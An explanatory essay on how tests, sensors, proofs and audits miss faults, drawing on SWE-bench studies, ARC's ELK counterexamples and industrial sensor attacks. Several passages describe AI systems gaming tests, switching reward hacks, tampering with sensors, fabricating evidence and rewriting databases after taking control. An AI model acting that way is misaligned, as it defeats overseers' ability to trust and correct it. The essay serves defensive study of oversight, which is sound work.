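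Programmers have a partial substitute, because software can list the lines of a program that no test runs. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) distinguish these coverage gaps from "semantic blind spots", where the tests run the relevant code but accept a wrong result. They studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents write patches (changes to the code) to fix 500 real problems in Python projects. In one task, the program has to give a database password to another program as text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion to text and still passed the tests, because the only password in the tests was already text.

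Yu and colleagues first had a language model write extra tests, which rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised this only to 198. They then had the model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the tests, and adding tests to reject those patches raised the number to 251. Writing tests against particular failures helped more than finding untested lines. Both tests of the doubling function already run the only line in its body, so a search for untested lines would find none there.

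### Held-out sensors, hypothetical sensors and experiments

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers several ways to widen coverage when nobody knows what to look for, and describes how each could fail. It doesn't estimate how likely these failures are.

One proposal is to hold out some sensors, such as extra cameras or microphones, by not training the AI to predict their readings. People see these readings when they label cases, so they may notice tampering they would otherwise miss. The proposal fails if the AI learns a better human simulator, one that predicts the readings of all the sensors, including the held-out ones, and reports what a person who saw them all would believe. The AI might detect the extra sensors or infer their locations from the overseer's past behaviour. It doesn't even need to know which ones exist, since it can simulate a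 person seeing the readings of any sensor that might exist.

Still, a better-informed person is wrong less often, and so is a reporter that simulates one. If the labellers can see a fuel meter's readings, even this reporter will say that the plant bought its power. It will still make the errors that people would make with the full set of readings.

A held-out sensor can also be fooled by accident. A screen put up to fool one camera will also fool a held-out camera beside it. In an online discussion of the proposal, one participant argued that this problem gets worse as the number of known cameras grows. An AI facing a single camera might fake that camera's picture. If it faces a grid of cameras, making a counterfeit diamond may be easier than faking every picture, and the counterfeit would also fool any held-out camera. Held-out sensors should therefore work best when they take a different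 kind of measurement, so that fooling the known sensors doesn't also fool them. A glass replica that fools a hundred cameras could still have the wrong weight. Holding out one of four delivery meters, however, would gain nothing. The hidden tests that Gabor and colleagues used had a similar weakness, because they were drawn from the same pool as the visible ones.

Building sensors is expensive, so another proposal is to have a model predict what unbuilt sensors would read. The overseer installs randomly chosen sensors and trains the model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. People can then request predictions for many other sensors without building them. The training should also make the model more likely to represent facts that the usual measurements miss, such as how much fuel the plant burns.

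Every sensor in the training data was real, so a model that can distinguish real sensors from missing ones was never trained to predict what a missing one would show. Given a description of a missing sensor, it might predict what the dataset would contain if somebody had typed in that description, which could be very different from what the sensor would have read. Even a correct prediction could be useless, because an AI that finds and tampers with every sensor would have tampered with this one too, and the model would correctly predict the faked value.

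In the post's most extreme example, an army of tiny machines replaces everything in the room with fakes. If someone breaks a fake egg, the machines make the cracking sound and produce a yolk, so no sensor reveals the replacement. The Alignment Research Center notes that this is a problem only if the overseer sees nothing suspicious in the actions that build such an army. The example also involves deliberate deception, whereas someone who left a plant idle only because buying was cheaper would have no reason to fake the readings of a fuel meter they didn't know about.

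The overseer can also investigate after the event. For example, a second AI might explain how to build an X-ray machine that shows the vault is empty. But the first AI may have tampered with the instruments needed for the experiment, or with the means of carrying it out. The overseer could instead use the sensors and motors that the first AI relies on, since sabotaging those would cripple that AI too. However, the first AI may have built other tools or copies of itself, or hidden the information it needs inside a harmless-looking video.

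Experiments can also create false evidence. An AI meant to find signs of tampering could tamper with the vault itself and present the result as a finding. If it can do this to any vault, the evidence doesn't show whether anyone had tampered with it beforehand. Allowing only experiments that people fully understand would prevent this, but then a human experimenter has to outwit a very capable manipulator.

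Another idea is to treat a vault as suspicious if a short series of actions is enough to make something look wrong. This assumes that revealing old tampering takes less work than faking new evidence. In the post's example, an AI that spends 10N + 100 steps tampering leaves a situation that takes N steps to expose. A simple job of 200 steps takes 10 to expose. But a job of 3,100 steps takes 300, more than the 200 needed to fake evidence in an untouched vault, so the vault with the most tampering looks the safest. (The post uses a job of 1,100 steps, which would take only 100 to expose and so doesn't quite make the point.)

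These obstacles are minor when nobody is hiding anything. Running `add(1, 2)` immediately exposes the doubling function, and the only hard part is thinking to try that input.

### Hidden sensors in a chemical plant

Giraldo, Urbina and colleagues (2020), in *The More the Merrier*, tested something close to held-out sensors on industrial equipment. They define hidden measurements as quantities that a plant could measure but doesn't use to control anything. An intruder who studies the plant's network may not discover the sensors for these quantities, because they don't have to transmit until the security system requests a reading.

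For the test, the researchers connected the Tennessee-Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, to a real industrial controller. The reactor's pressure is normally 2,800 kilopascals, and the plant shuts down at 3,000. A detector predicted each reading of the pressure sensor (sensor 7) from earlier readings and valve commands, and raised an alarm if the actual reading was too far from the prediction.

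When the attacker added 10 to every reading, the sudden jump set off the alarm. An attacker who knew how the detector worked instead sent false values that stayed just within the allowed distance. The controller responded to these values, and the real pressure climbed until the plant shut down, but the detector never raised an alarm.

The researchers then added sensor 13, which measures pressure in a separator, another part of the plant. In normal operation, its readings had a correlation of 0.96 with sensor 7's. It exposed the careful attack quickly, because the pressure in the separator rose along with the real pressure in the reactor. An attacker who also stayed within the limits of the two-sensor detector could change the pressure only slightly. Adding sensor 19, whose readings had almost no correlation with the reactor pressure, didn't prevent the shutdown.

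The study's rule for choosing sensors was meant for tampering and should be applied carefully to shared blind spots. A fourth delivery meter would correlate perfectly with the other three and still be useless. A high correlation in normal times lets the overseer predict a sensor's reading and notice when the actual reading differs, which wasn't possible with sensor 19. But the new sensor must also respond separately when something goes wrong. Sensor 13 did so because it measured real pressure at a different point, while the attacker changed only what sensor 7 reported.

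### Programs that pass the old tests and fail new ones

Most of the evidence about how much existing measurements miss comes from software, because researchers can easily write new tests and run them on old programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) expanded a benchmark of 164 problems from about 10 tests per problem to 764. The largest drop in language models' success rates ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts the models had.

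One of the wrong programs, written by ChatGPT, was supposed to return a sorted list of the elements that two lists share. It sorted the elements but then converted them to a set, which doesn't preserve order. With the original test inputs, they happened to come out in order anyway. Liu and colleagues also found that about 16 selected tests per problem worked almost as well as all 764, so the choice of inputs mattered far more than their number.

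Later studies have looked at larger programs. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) noticed that SWE-bench Verified ran only the test files that developers had changed when they fixed each problem. When the researchers ran the rest of the developers' tests, 7.8% of accepted patches failed. After comparing patches with the developers' own fixes and inspecting a sample by hand, they estimated that about 11% of accepted patches were wrong. One of these was supposed to stop a program from wrongly rejecting coordinates as imaginary. It switched off the check, so the program also accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

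*UTBoost* (2025) reports that new AI-written tests rejected 15.7% of accepted patches, but only on 26 tasks whose original tests were inadequate. Yu and colleagues found that the same method rejected about 1% of patches in a larger collection covering the whole benchmark, while their own tests rejected nearly 20%.

Human programmers exploit such gaps too, presumably mostly by accident. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write tests for problems from AtCoder, a programming competition site. The agents saw each problem and one correct solution, but not the submissions under review.

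*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead examines each accepted solution and then writes tests for it. An AI agent lists what the task requires, looks for a requirement that the solution may violate, and writes a test for that requirement. The test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and the solution under review fails it. A second agent then checks that the task asks for the tested behaviour.

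| Study | Programs that had passed | Share that the new tests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Patches from three AI tools on SWE-bench Verified | 7.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 patches from 30 AI agents on SWE-bench Verified | 19.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | 20,375 human programs on AtCoder | 2.9% with one AI auditor, 4.4% with five |
| Yao and colleagues | 4,487 solutions by recent AI models on five benchmarks | 34.4% |

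These shares measure different things. On SWE-bench Verified alone, Yao and colleagues rejected only 7.6%, far fewer than Yu and colleagues, but Yao and colleagues tested a newer model and counted only violations of what the task asked for. Their highest rates were 43.5% on DeepSWE and 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, although the second figure covers just 28 solutions. The makers of both benchmarks had written new tests to avoid the weaknesses of older ones.

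One DeepSWE task was to produce compressed data smaller than a baseline, and the official test compared only the lengths. When an agent's data was too long, its program cut it to one byte less than the baseline. The result passed the test but was no longer a valid compressed file. Nobody had altered the test, and it measured the length correctly.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) points out that adding tests can only reduce the number of wrong programs that pass, but may also make correct ones fail. In its sample of 257 problems with generated tests, fewer wrong programs passed on 120 problems. On 134, some known-correct solutions began to fail, though usually only a few did. Yu and colleagues had to correct their tests on 53 of 500 tasks because the tests would have rejected valid alternatives.

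The answer key can also have a blind spot. Xie and colleagues took the expected answers from eight accepted solutions per problem. A vote among 80 solutions later overturned 125 of their findings, 123 of them on one problem where the consensus of the eight was wrong. TestJack depends on one reference solution, so it cannot reject a program for an error that the reference also makes.

The comparison between methods in TestJack also suggests that examining solutions exposes more failures than studying the task alone. Tests from Yu and colleagues' method, which doesn't examine the solutions under review, found only 9.9% of the failures that individual audits had found on three of the benchmarks. An agent that studied the task for missing requirements found 13.4%. Yao and colleagues then audited randomly chosen solutions, up to three per task, and ran every test that exposed a failure on all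 the other solutions to that task. This found 72.4% of the failures at about 15% of the cost of auditing every solution. It was less reliable than individual audits, since about half the solutions it rejected had passed theirs, which the researchers blame mainly on unclear task descriptions.

### What a proof covers

A machine-checked proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs, whereas even ten thousand tests sample only a few. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

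EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points, the places where a testing program feeds data into a library. They show that, on a modelled processor and operating system, the compiled programs exit normally for every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

Within those bounds, the proof rules out this kind of bug for every input. But a library that calculates the wrong answer without crashing would still satisfy the proof, and so would the doubling function. If someone specified only that `add(x, x)` must equal `2 * x`, a proof would succeed for every number and have the same gap as the two original tests. To rule out the doubling function, the specification has to require `x + y` for all pairs of inputs. A proof removes the need to choose test inputs,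 but someone still has to decide what the program should do.

### Random audits

An audit is a more thorough measurement that an overseer applies to only some cases. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) compared an audit with a consistency check on scientific programs, each with a log, a results file and a report. In 49 faulty cases, these records disagreed. In another 25, Dong had written the same wrong number into all three, for example by making a result a thousand times too large.

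The consistency check, which traced every reported number to its source, flagged all 49 of the inconsistent cases and none of the 25 consistent ones. An AI auditor that could also read the code flagged 23 of those 25, and 21 of its explanations were sound. It usually worked out what the program should produce and compared that with the report. The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 cases meant to be correct, although eight of those flags identified real mistakes in how Dong had built those cases.

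Suppose an overseer audits positive cases at random, a share p of them are fake, and the audit recognises a share d of the fakes. The chance of catching at least one in n audits is:

```
1 − (1 − p × d)^n
```

If 1% of positives are fake and the audit recognises every one, 300 audits find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A weaker audit needs a larger sample:

| Share of fakes the audit recognises | Chance that 300 audits find one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
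|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 299 |
| 30% | 59% | 998 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |
| None | 0% | No number is enough |

The last row shows a shared blind spot. If the auditor looks only at the delivery meters, it approves the idle plant every time. A clean record of 300 audits is therefore evidence only that fakes the audit can recognise are rare.

The 30% row is realistic for at least one AI auditor. Dong gave it 110 programs that had passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. A single reading flagged 10.7% of them. Eight readings together flagged 30%, but also flagged 16% of correct programs. At those rates, 300 audits that included three fakes would produce about 48 false alarms and catch one fake on average, so somebody would still have to sort through the flags.

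Auditors from three model families failed to flag 57 of the 110 programs. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these, the task description didn't specify what the program should do in the case the hidden test checked. More readings can't supply a requirement that is missing from the description.

One success can still justify many audits, because the overseer can often use it to find a new measurement that is easy to apply to every case. For example, after discovering a single secret purchase, the plant's overseer would know to install a fuel meter.

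### When to stop adding measurements

No set of measurements can show that it is complete, because its readings can't reveal a state that looks just like another. The rank calculation for the plant's meters now finds no gap, but only because it assumes that all the fuel drives the generator. Let w be fuel that passes through the meter without generating anything:

```
readings  =  (g + b,  2.5 g + w)

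(g, b, w) = (100, 0, 0)      gives  100, 250
(g, b, w) = (0, 100, 250)    gives  100, 250
```

A steady fall in new discoveries doesn't prove that every fault has been found either. The five AI auditors on AtCoder each found between 514 and 597 faulty programs and 906 in total, so each missed at least a third of what the group found. Nobody knows how many all five missed. Dong's main auditor was still finding new faults on its eighth reading. Another had almost stopped, but it gave the same verdict nearly every time, so the lack of new discoveries didn't mean that no faults remained.

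Training makes the problem harder, because an AI trained on the improved measurements may learn to exploit whatever gap remains. The model that switched tricks after Lyu and colleagues blocked its first one did this on a small scale. The Alignment Research Center warns that overseers who keep strengthening their measurements could get systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

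New measurements can still discourage cheating by making it more expensive. If a plant buys 250 megawatts of power and wastes the matching amount of fuel to hide the purchase, it pays for both, so generating the power honestly is cheaper. But if the plant can send the fuel through the meter and then resell it, cheating may become cheaper again. The overseer doesn't need to close every gap, as long as every remaining way of cheating costs more than doing the job.

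The Alignment Research Center considers a similar strategy of making tampering with sensors harder than doing the intended task. In its favour, other AI systems could help design the sensors and search for weaknesses. The overseer also only has to judge whether a particular record might involve tampering, and can reject anything odd. The Center observes that it is almost unimaginable for a human rebellion today to succeed without leaving any trace.

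The post also gives two reasons for worry. If a sensor reading is whatever ends up in a database, an AI that took control could rewrite the database afterwards, however good the sensors were. And the world could be very unstable if the most capable AI systems would gain from tampering and only the defenders' physical advantage stopped them.

Audits become somewhat less useful when their results are used in training. Suppose 0.9% of positive cases are fakes that the audit can detect and 0.1% are fakes that it can't. Penalising everything the audit finds might eliminate the first group. If the second kind earns the same reward for less effort, it could then grow from 0.1% to 5% while the audits found nothing. Keeping audit results out of the reward avoids this pressure, but the overseer then can't use them to train the AI to behave better.
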